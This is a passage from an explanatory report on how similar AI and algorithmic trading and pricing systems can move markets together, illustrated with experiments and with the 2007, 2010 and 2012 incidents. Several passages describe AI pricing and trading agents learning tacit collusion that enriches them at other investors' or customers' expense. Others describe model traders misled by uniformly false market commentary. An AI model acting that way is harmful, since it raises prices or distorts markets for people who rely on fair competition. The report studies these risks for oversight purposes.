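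Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but this could be because they were also moving towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so the result is inconclusive.

### Seven models in 64 trading scenarios

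In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied trades, which can move a market, unlike exam answers. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value. They had each model answer every scenario five times and averaged its answers.

They then split each trade into a part that the price gap explains and a remainder. Suppose a share costs $100 and is worth $120, and a model usually buys one share for every dollar of gap. If it buys 30 shares, the gap explains 20 and the other 10 are the remainder. The explained part pushes the price towards the share's value. The remainder can push the price in either direction, and remainders cancel out across firms only if they are unrelated.

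For each of the 21 pairs of models, Ross and colleagues calculated the correlation between the remainders. They compared it with the pair's average capability on two public measures: MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders on both measures. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Capability and provider together accounted for 58 per cent of the variation between pairs on MMLU-Pro and 48 per cent on the Arena ratings.

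Ross and colleagues estimate the variance of one model's remainder at 0.021. They put the floor, which is the part that averaging can't remove, at 0.010. The average correlation is therefore about 0.010/0.021 = 0.48. Suppose ten firms of equal size each use a different model of this kind. By the variance formula used for the electricity suppliers, their combined remainder has a variance of

(0.021 − 0.010)/10 + 0.010 = 0.0111

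If the models were independent, it would be 0.0021, less than a fifth as much. The typical size of the combined remainder is 27 per cent smaller than a single firm's, but with independent models it would be 68 per cent smaller. Ten firms therefore diversify about as well as 1.9 independent firms, and a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 2.1. The ten firms diversify even less if several of them use the same model.

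### How much weight the correlation can bear

The 21 pairs contain much less information than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. One unusual model can shift the whole result, yet an ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent. Tieman and Markou, who had 38 models, dealt with this problem by resampling whole models when they calculated their margins of error.

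The finding about providers doesn't establish that the provider is irrelevant, because only three of the 21 pairs of models share one. The paper's main text reports seven models, but its appendix lists eight, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whichever model is left out, three pairs share a provider, and only a very large effect would show up reliably in so few.

The measures of capability also differ on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which ranks third of the eight listed models on the Arena ratings but seventh on MMLU-Pro. With so few models, one model's rank could affect the results.

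Another problem is that the regression separating the explained part from the remainder used only the price gap, although the scenarios deliberately varied volatility, price movements and analysts' views. If every model sensibly buys fewer shares when volatility is high, that common response ends up in the remainder and counts as correlation, even if the models have no flaw in common. Capable models may respond to such information more consistently, while weaker ones add random noise that hides the pattern. Correlation would then rise with capability even if shared flaws did not, much as it can when an analysis ignores the difficulty of questions.

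Ross and colleagues accept that the remainder may include well-reasoned trades. A market still has to absorb those trades if they all arrive together, so the objection weakens the explanation of why models act alike more than the claim that they act alike.

They also checked the floor by drawing groups of two to eight models at random. Because a draw could include the same model twice, even seven independent models would produce a floor of about 0.003. The measured floor is over three times as high, which suggests the correlation is real but the check is less independent than it appears.

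Other work also supports a link between models' similarity and their capability, but doesn't establish its cause. Kim and colleagues found this link on both leaderboards. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that average agreement was 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. But its 2026 models were mostly closed and included several frontier models, while its 2024 models were mostly open and included no frontier models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of release date from that of capability.

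### How false commentary reversed the benefit

Ross and colleagues next built a market in a single share and ran it for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 two thirds of the way through. Some traders were language models and the rest, called noise traders, bought and sold at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

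The more language models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. When all the traders were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the price was off by about $1.33 on average. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the error was $1.69, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was $2.10. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded the most cautiously on any given gap between price and true value, so it corrected mispricing more slowly. Similar behaviour helped here because the models all pushed the price in the right direction.

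In another version, every trader saw eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the models still beat the noise traders. When all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors rose steeply with the share of language models. Errors in markets made up entirely of models were five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. All the models' orders moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed, but only 68 per cent of Gemini's, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did when it was false.

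A firm that tested its trader on ordinary news could therefore have recorded a perfect score for direction. A change in what all the traders read made the same model destabilise the market instead of stabilising it.

The size of the effect is much weaker evidence about real markets. The commentary included an instruction to use the lower estimate, and a trader who accepts that estimate values a $120 share at less than $100, so large errors follow almost automatically. The noise traders were an easy baseline because they can't read commentary and so couldn't be misled by it. A fairer comparison would give human traders or conventional trading programs the same false information.

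The experiment also did not separate the effect of false information from the effect of shared information. That would require a version in which each trader received different false commentary, so that some errors could cancel out. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. Each market contained copies of just one model, so the correlation between different companies' models, measured in the 64 scenarios, did not affect the market results.

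### Whether several providers give real diversity

A second provider can protect a firm from an outage at the first, but it may not protect it from both providers' models making the same wrong judgement.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing the model helps. They built markets in which AI traders bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. A market of ten copies of one model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy (70.2 per cent). Forty copies did no better. Across four families of small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families.

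The table converts the correlations from several experiments into the number of independent firms that would diversify equally well.

| Experiment | Task | Average correlation | Ten equal firms are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, copies of one model | Choosing between two answers | 0.68 | 1.4 firms |
| Begin and colleagues, different families | Choosing between two answers | 0.40 | 2.2 firms |
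| Ross and colleagues, seven models | Trading a share | 0.48 | 1.9 firms |
| Spiro, three models | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 firms |

Some of the correlation in all four rows may come from hard questions or sensible common responses, so the last column probably understates the diversity available. The two rows from Begin and colleagues make the fairest comparison because the questions were the same. Moving from one model to several raised the figure for ten firms from 1.4 to 2.2, which is a real improvement but still far below ten.

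Knowing which companies made two models is an unreliable way to tell whether they behave differently. Kim and colleagues found that on the Helm leaderboard, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it raised agreement by almost 7 points, a larger effect than a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points there.

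*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, in a test of automated fact-checking, the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Training the same model again adds little diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two judges, models that assess other models' answers, built from one base model with the same training method but different random starting points. The second judge added only about a tenth of what an independent judge would have.

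Telling AI models to choose differently from each other doesn't stop them from making similar choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different language models picked the same option 37 per cent of the time when simply asked to choose. When told to match each other without communicating, they succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. When told to avoid each other's choice, they matched 9 per cent of the time, more often than people did.

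Overlapping training data is one plausible cause of these similarities, and training methods may be another. Begin and colleagues examined preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. It raised the correlation between copies of one small model from 0.56 to 0.80, and between copies of a larger one from 0.47 to 0.75. Because they compared each model before and after that stage, the results are good evidence that it makes copies of a model more alike, but they don't show that it makes different companies' models more alike.

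Comparing models' outputs is more reliable than comparing their labels. Tieman and Markou measured how well ordinary replies from two models compress together, since texts with shared patterns take less space when stored as one file, and adjusted for how often each character appeared. The pairs whose replies differed most on this measure had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Similarity in what the replies meant did not predict shared failure. The method needs no access to a model's inner workings, so a regulator could use it even on proprietary models. But the relationship is fairly weak, and they have not tested whether choosing dissimilar pairs makes a group more reliable.

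### How trial and error can empty a sound fund

AI models trained in quite different ways might fail in different ways. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that summarises their European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI as investors in a mutual fund. Each investor chose whether to redeem its shares or stay. A weak enough fund fails whatever the investors do, and a strong enough fund survives even if they all redeem. Between these extremes, a fund's survival depends on how many investors redeem.

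The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each action and updates it after every payoff. These investors all redeemed their shares, even from funds strong enough to survive every investor redeeming.

For example, suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth, when the fund defaults. Staying therefore pays 1.8 on average. A learner starts with each action's score equal to its average payoff. In each round, it takes the action with the higher score, then moves that score halfway towards the payoff it just received.

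| Round | Action | Payoff | Score for staying | Score for redeeming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Stay | 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Stay | 2 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Stay | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Redeem | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Redeem | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After a single default, the learner never stays again, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct its score. The chance of at least one default within 20 rounds is 88 per cent. Learners invested in the same fund would experience the default and leave at the same time. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either.

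The trap depends on how the developer sets up the learner. Q-learning programs normally try other actions at random occasionally. In the example, one lucky trial would raise the score for staying to 1.49 and free the learner. If the score moved only a tenth of the way towards each payoff, a single default would lower it from 1.80 to 1.62, and the learner would stay. The result from Anand and colleagues is therefore a warning about one way of learning from losses, and may not apply to every trading system that uses reinforcement learning. It also differs from collusion, where pricing algorithms learn to coordinate for profit, because this coordination left all the investors worse off.

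The second kind of investor was a language model, and none of these redeemed from a strong fund. In the middle range, some stayed and others redeemed, even though the models and their instructions were identical. Economic theory allows two outcomes there, everyone staying or everyone redeeming, because each investor does best by doing what the others do. The prompt gave no reason to expect one or the other, and the models made different predictions about the other investors in their written reasoning.

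Anand and colleagues then gave each investor its own imprecise reading of the fund's health. These separate readings made the language models act alike. A poor reading suggests that the fund is weak and that other investors have probably received poor readings too, which gives an investor a reason to redeem. A good reading suggests the opposite and gives a reason to stay invested. The readings didn't change the Q-learners' behaviour, which depended on past payoffs.

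Private information can make AI investors more predictable without making the market safer. If most of their private readings are poor, they could start a run that a divided group would have avoided.

### Language models against human traders

The most reassuring results come from the Federal Reserve. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeats a 2009 experiment in which 32 financial professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see what earlier traders did. The paper defines herding narrowly, as disregarding one's own signal and following the market.

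In one version, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value. The price then fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other version, there is only a 15 per cent chance that any news exists. Traders who receive a signal know there is news, but the market maker who sets the price does not, and so adjusts it too cautiously. After a run of purchases, buying can then be profitable even for a trader with a bad signal.

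Hansen and Lee (2026) set out the results in slides under the same title. The AI figures are averages of four language models.

| Share of decisions | Humans, news certain | AI, news certain | Humans, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the market regardless of signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

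Individual models differed widely, which is not clear from the averages. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 37 per cent, less often than the humans. The remaining decisions were mostly cautious ones, such as acting on one colour of signal and not trading on the other.

The models avoided herding largely because they ignored useful information in earlier trades. In one session, the price was 62, and four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied only on its signal, valuing the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. The correct values, accounting for the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal.

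Hansen and Lee then added guidance on how to maximise profit to the prompt. The models went from herding in 0 per cent of decisions to herding in 47 per cent, and all of this herding was profitable on average. In the version with uncertain news, the mean payoff almost quadrupled, from 3.80 to 14.95. A firm that tested the two prompts for profit would therefore choose the one that herds. The finding that AI herds less than people applies to models without such guidance, which a trading firm has good reason to add.

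Even the models' rational behaviour depended on the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals 99 per cent of the time. With the colours swapped, they did so only 51 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they traded the wrong way on both signals.

In a conference discussion of the study, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI trader when almost everything available to it is public. Liu also pointed out that the human results date from before 2009, and suggested that the models might avoid herding because specialists had trained them to.

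### Why the experiments disagree

Liu's question about private information explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose ten traders each receive a separate signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all follow their own. The chance that all ten are wrong together is about six in a million. If all ten read the same signal, that chance is 30 per cent. No trader in either case ignores a signal to follow the crowd, so Hansen and Lee would record no herding. Under the broader definition, which counts many traders moving in one direction for any reason, the traders who share a signal herd every time.

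Ross and colleagues gave their traders the same commentary, while Hansen and Lee gave theirs separate signals. The two results can both be right, since AI traders may be less inclined than people to copy others but still move together because they read the same news in the same way. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* describes a trading simulation that isolates the effect of shared information by varying how many of the same documents the AI traders look up, and it attributes herding to that overlap.

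Models can also copy each other when they have no other basis for choosing. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports on an experiment with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each AI agent started with one of two arbitrary options, saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. The groups moved towards agreement. In the middle range of the fund experiment, the language models also had no basis for choosing, but they split, possibly because they had to predict the other investors' choices instead of seeing them.

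Experiments with simulated asset markets have also produced mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices close to fundamental value and ended up with more similar portfolios than human traders did. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, as human investors often do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of language models will produce a bubble.

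These markets differed in their rules, models and prompts, and *Dissecting AI Trading* found that prompts could substantially change how its traders behaved. There may therefore be no general answer to whether AI makes markets more or less stable, since that depends partly on prompts that each firm writes for itself or that many firms receive from the same vendor.

### What a simulation can establish

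Simulations are good at testing causes because an experimenter can change the commentary, the prompt or one stage of training and keep everything else the same. That is very difficult in a real market, where news, prices and traders all change together. A simulation can also prove that a failure is possible, such as traders mispricing a share when they all read the same false report, even though each passed its own tests.

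The experiment can't show how often such a failure would occur or how large it would be. Both depend on how much money follows similar models, whether staff or trading limits stop bad orders, and who is willing to trade on the other side. Ross and colleagues also had to choose how far each order moved the price, and results can depend strongly on that choice, as in the earlier example of ten funds.

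Tieman and Markou recommend comparing complete deployed systems, including their instructions, memory and tools, because these additions could make the systems more or less alike than their underlying models. A bank's own data might make its AI trader unusual, while a vendor's standard template could make fifty firms' AI traders nearly identical. Tests of the models alone would miss both effects. The results also age quickly. The newest model in Hansen and Lee's main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in early 2025, and several generations of models have become available to firms since.

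These experiments are even less informative about power grids. None of them tested systems that forecast electricity demand or control batteries, and many such systems learn from weather and meter readings instead of text. These systems may well make correlated errors, since firms in one region face the same weather, but chatbots' exam answers can't be used to estimate how large the correlation is.

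## What trading and pricing records show

Failures like those that researchers simulate with AI traders have already happened in real markets with older programs. Records of these failures show how similar systems at many firms interact, and how little of this each firm could see at the time. The records are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the programs followed rules that people had written.

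### Funds that lost money together in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent in a week. Most of the funds were market-neutral. A computer model chose shares to buy and an equal value of shares to sell short, so that the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market were meant to cancel out.

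The funds kept their holdings secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructed the week with a simulated fund. Each day the fund bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, taking larger positions in shares that were further from the average. The table compares its returns with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The third column assumes the fund borrowed enough to hold positions worth eight times its capital, which multiplies each gain or loss by four.

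| Date | Simulated fund | With borrowing | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The index rose on the first two days while the fund lost money. Khandani and Lo attribute this to at least one large fund selling off its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after mortgage losses. It had to sell the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and buy back the shares it had shorted, which pushed their prices up. A fund with similar positions lost money on both sets of shares. This had little effect on the index because the selling and buying roughly offset each other.

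Other funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which added to the pressure, as in the earlier example of ten funds with the same selling rule. Khandani and Lo call these cuts both prudent and disastrous. A fund that held its positions until Friday recovered most of its losses, but one that had cut them by Thursday missed much of the rebound.

The rebound is good evidence for this explanation. If the strategies had stopped working, nothing would have made prices reverse so sharply. A fund's model could have been sound throughout. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If one large fund abandons the strategy quickly, every other fund using it loses money, whatever the strategy's merits.

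They give two likely reasons why the funds were so alike. The funds' models learned from the same historical data, which pointed to the same profitable patterns, and many managers used risk software from the same few vendors. Borrowing made the similarity more dangerous. As more competitors entered, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57 per cent in 1998 to 0.15 per cent in 2006. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a manager needed almost four times the leverage.

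A fund could see its own losses and a calm index, but not how many others held the same positions. Testing against the previous crisis would not have helped much. Khandani and Lo ran their strategy through August and September 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and found no comparable damage.

In their first paper, Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. But after studying about 805 million share trades from July to September 2007, they suggested in a second paper (Khandani and Lo, 2008) that even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. They dated one burst of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. The simulated fund still made a small profit over the whole of 6 August, so daily results would have given little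 warning.

The trade data also suggest that market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August. That left fewer traders to absorb the funds' orders.

All this evidence is indirect. The data do not identify the traders, so Khandani and Lo cannot say whether one fund had to sell or several managers cautiously reduced their risk without realising how crowded the strategy was. Settling that would take position records from many funds, or from the brokers who lent to them.

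### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American regulators had trading records for the flash crash, when share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The CFTC and SEC, which oversee futures and shares respectively, jointly reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the report concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500.

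| Time (p.m.) | Event in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An asset manager's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts on balance, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price drops about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
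| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then rises |

The asset manager wanted to protect its portfolio against a further fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers.

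High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds and avoids holding much for long, broke that link. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the selling program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass another 20,000 among themselves in that first minute, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. The fast traders' efforts to get rid of their contracts therefore made the program sell more contracts into the market, and sell them faster.

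Meanwhile, many automated buyers withdrew. Firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far or incoming data looked wrong, and both happened that afternoon. Each pause protected one firm from trading on bad information, but together they removed the buyers that sellers needed. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a cent, because the only remaining bids were placeholders that nobody expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

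The asset manager's share of the blame is disputed. The firm said it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract in that hour and accounted for about 1 per cent of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The exchange said the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was running. The firm had also sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and the market recovered while it sold the other 40,000.

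These are reasonable objections to blaming one order for the whole crash. But share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when much of the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Buyers had also returned to the market by the time of the later sales. The joint account can be right even if the order was not unusually large relative to volume, as long as it was large relative to demand from the remaining buyers.

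The asset manager could see its program selling at the rate it had set, a fast trader could see its own holdings staying small, and everyone could see the falling price and enormous volume. But regulators had to combine records identifying the account behind each trade to discover that the fast traders as a group were absorbing almost none of the selling. They published the result on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a consolidated audit trail, partly to reconstruct such events faster.

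### A fault that one firm could have found

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through a mistake of its own. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new trading software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the missed server.

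When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server kept sending new orders to the market without detecting that it had already filled the originals. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight could have found the fault by having a second technician compare the software on its eight servers, and a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders within minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. The SEC penalised Knight under a rule that already required brokers to control the orders they send.

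Knight's orders also affected other investors by moving the prices of shares they held. But the cause lay in one firm's equipment, and fixing it would have prevented the losses. No similar repair at one firm would have prevented the events of August 2007. In 2010, a price limit in the asset manager's program might have helped considerably, but the fast traders and the withdrawing buyers would still have reacted similarly to the next large order. Single-firm assurance is therefore the right remedy for a case like Knight's, but only part of the remedy for the other two.

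### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

Systems at different firms can also do harm without causing a crash by learning to keep prices high. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every day. The table shows the first station's daily profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 10 | 2 |
| Charge low | 15 | 6 |

If the stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did, so both would charge it and earn 6. Over many days, each station can respond to what the other did the day before. Suppose both charge the high price, then one undercuts the other and earns 15 that day. If its rival responds with one day of low prices, the undercutter earns 15 + 6 = 21 over two days, slightly more than the 20 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If the low prices last two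 days, it earns 27 over three days instead of 30, so undercutting no longer pays.

A program can learn this through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the mutual fund experiment. Here its scores depend on the situation, such as "both charged the high price yesterday", and reflect later profits as well as today's. Whenever the program tries undercutting, its rival's response lowers the score for undercutting. It eventually stops, even though nobody told it to cooperate and the programs never exchanged a message.

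*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. In each round, two programs chose among 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the previous round. On average, they ended up earning about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over normal competition.

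High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back up over several rounds. We would expect this pattern if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

The extra profit shrank but did not disappear with more competitors, falling to 64 per cent of the monopoly gain with three firms and 56 per cent with four. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need about eight years, although a vendor could train the program in a simulation first. The simulated market was also very stable, and the programs all learned in the same way.

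Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the idea to trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulated market, several AI traders have information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade on it aggressively, the price quickly reflects it and their profits disappear, so they earn more as a group by trading less aggressively. The AI traders learned to do this in two ways.

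When there was little random trading, the AI traders could tell from the price when one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others retaliated, as in the petrol example. When random trading hid such behaviour, they still held back, because they had wrongly given up on aggressive trading after unlucky losses. The fund's investors gave up on staying in a similar way, but the AI traders' shared mistake made them richer at other investors' expense. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss this second pattern.

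### Evidence from petrol stations and flats

German petrol stations have to report every price change to the country's competition authority, which makes the data public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened as pricing software spread. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change their prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

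Stations with no nearby competitor earned no more after they adopted the software. In places with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted it. The increase was 28 per cent and began about a year after adoption.

Better demand prediction alone would hardly explain this pattern, because stations without competitors should have benefited from it too. The delay also fits programs that learn gradually. However, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software, and they could not see how it worked. Stations may also have adopted it when local conditions were changing. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each brand's decisions across the country to predict adoption at its individual stations.

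A station owner who looked only at the station's own accounts would have seen a successful investment, but could not have told whether the margin rose because the station's prices were better or because its rival had stopped competing. Telling the two apart required comparing many places, which was possible only because the law required every station to report.

Later field studies found other ways pricing software can raise prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) studied online retailers that updated their prices at different speeds. A slow retailer has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will respond within the hour, so prices can stay high even when nobody retaliates or learns to collude. Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024) examined American landlords who used pricing software. It found their pricing more consistent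 with coordination than with independent competition, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a typical affected flat. The landlords' use of the same few vendors could explain this coordination, even if separate programs did not learn to coordinate.

Collusion by AI is a concern in electricity and gas, but no case has been documented so far. Ofgem raised the possibility when it launched an earlier consultation, according to City AM's *Ofgem: Energy watchdog to consult over AI's risk to industry collusion*. Wholesale electricity markets have some features that made collusion easier in the simulations. The same few generators often compete every half hour, and they can see many of each other's past prices. But demand and the weather change constantly, which would make it harder for a program to identify why its profits had fallen.

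### Whether AI is making portfolios more alike

The funds of 2007 became alike without modern AI, so a study of AI's effects has to separate AI from everything else that makes investors similar. Meng and Chen (2026) attempt this in a paper with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, as the report by Cecchetti and colleagues. Meng and Chen use almost 100 million entries from the quarterly reports that large American investment managers file on their holdings.

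The cosine similarity of two managers' portfolios is 0 if they share no holdings and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average across all pairs of managers rose from 0.089 between 2013 and 2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings also rose, from 38 to 52 per cent. During the Covid crisis in 2020, average similarity temporarily reached 0.131.

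The increase is probably real, but it could have occurred without any change in how managers invest. Suppose two funds each put $50 into the same technology share and $50 into a share that the other does not own. Their similarity is

(50 × 50) / (50² + 50²) = 0.5

If the technology share doubles in price, it becomes

(100 × 100) / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

although neither fund has traded. Large technology companies, which many managers held, rose much faster than most shares in those years. Index funds, which all copy the same lists of shares, also grew. Meng and Chen report further checks that account for index funds and exclude the largest companies, but these only remove some alternatives. They do not show that AI caused what remains.

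Meng and Chen don't observe which managers used AI, so they rely on an instrument, a variable that is supposed to predict AI use without affecting portfolio similarity in any other way. They take the share of each manager's early portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held stocks and multiply it by how similar other managers' portfolios became later. The first part is more obviously a sign that a manager held popular stocks than a sign of openness to technology, which is how Meng and Chen describe it. A portfolio of popular stocks will tend to become more like other portfolios as those stocks gain in value, with or without AI.

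The test of the instrument has the same weakness. It should show that the variable predicts AI use, but Meng and Chen interpret it as showing that the variable predicts a manager's convergence with others, which is the outcome they want to explain. They also report a correlation of 0.55 between the yearly number of company filings that mention AI and the similarity of portfolios. Both rose over the decade, as many unrelated things did. With one observation a year from 2013 to 2024, a correlation of 0.55 would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but they report significance at 1 per cent.

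Meng and Chen's main estimate is that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. They produced it by putting estimated values into a theoretical model, and they inferred one of those values, the share of managers that use AI, from the rise in similarity. Their figures for price movements within a day, which suggest that crashes are becoming faster and more correlated, also come from the model. They acknowledge this and describe their evidence on causes as suggestive. Their design does not isolate the effect of AI. To do that, researchers would need to know which managers use which models, and ideally to observe an event, such as an outage at one vendor, that took AI away from only some of them.

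*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) supports the idea that similarity matters most in a crisis. It covers international investment in the shares of 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Herding by algorithmic funds increased withdrawals after changes in American monetary policy, but only when markets were volatile. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. The result is weaker when the crisis of 2008 and 2009 is excluded. Because that crisis happened long before today's AI models, this study too is mainly evidence about algorithms in general.

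There may not yet be much autonomous AI trading to measure. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that this could change quickly. Even if people still place every order, firms that rely on similar models to analyse the same news could end up with the same positions.

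### Stopping the whole market

Since a firm cannot see the combined effect of everyone's orders, exchanges and regulators have built controls that act on every firm's orders at once. The simplest is a trading halt, or circuit breaker. American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. Circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

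Other halts cover a single product. The five-second pause in 2010 came from a system that checks for stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. If a chain of these orders would push the price too far, the system pauses trading so that new buyers can arrive. After the crash, regulators added halts for individual shares. At first, a 10 per cent move within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes. The current version sets a moving band around the recent price, blocks trades outside it, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

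The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the most encouraging example. CME Group, which runs the exchange, recorded that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but long for programs that react to each other in milliseconds. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, because prices had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have bought anyway.

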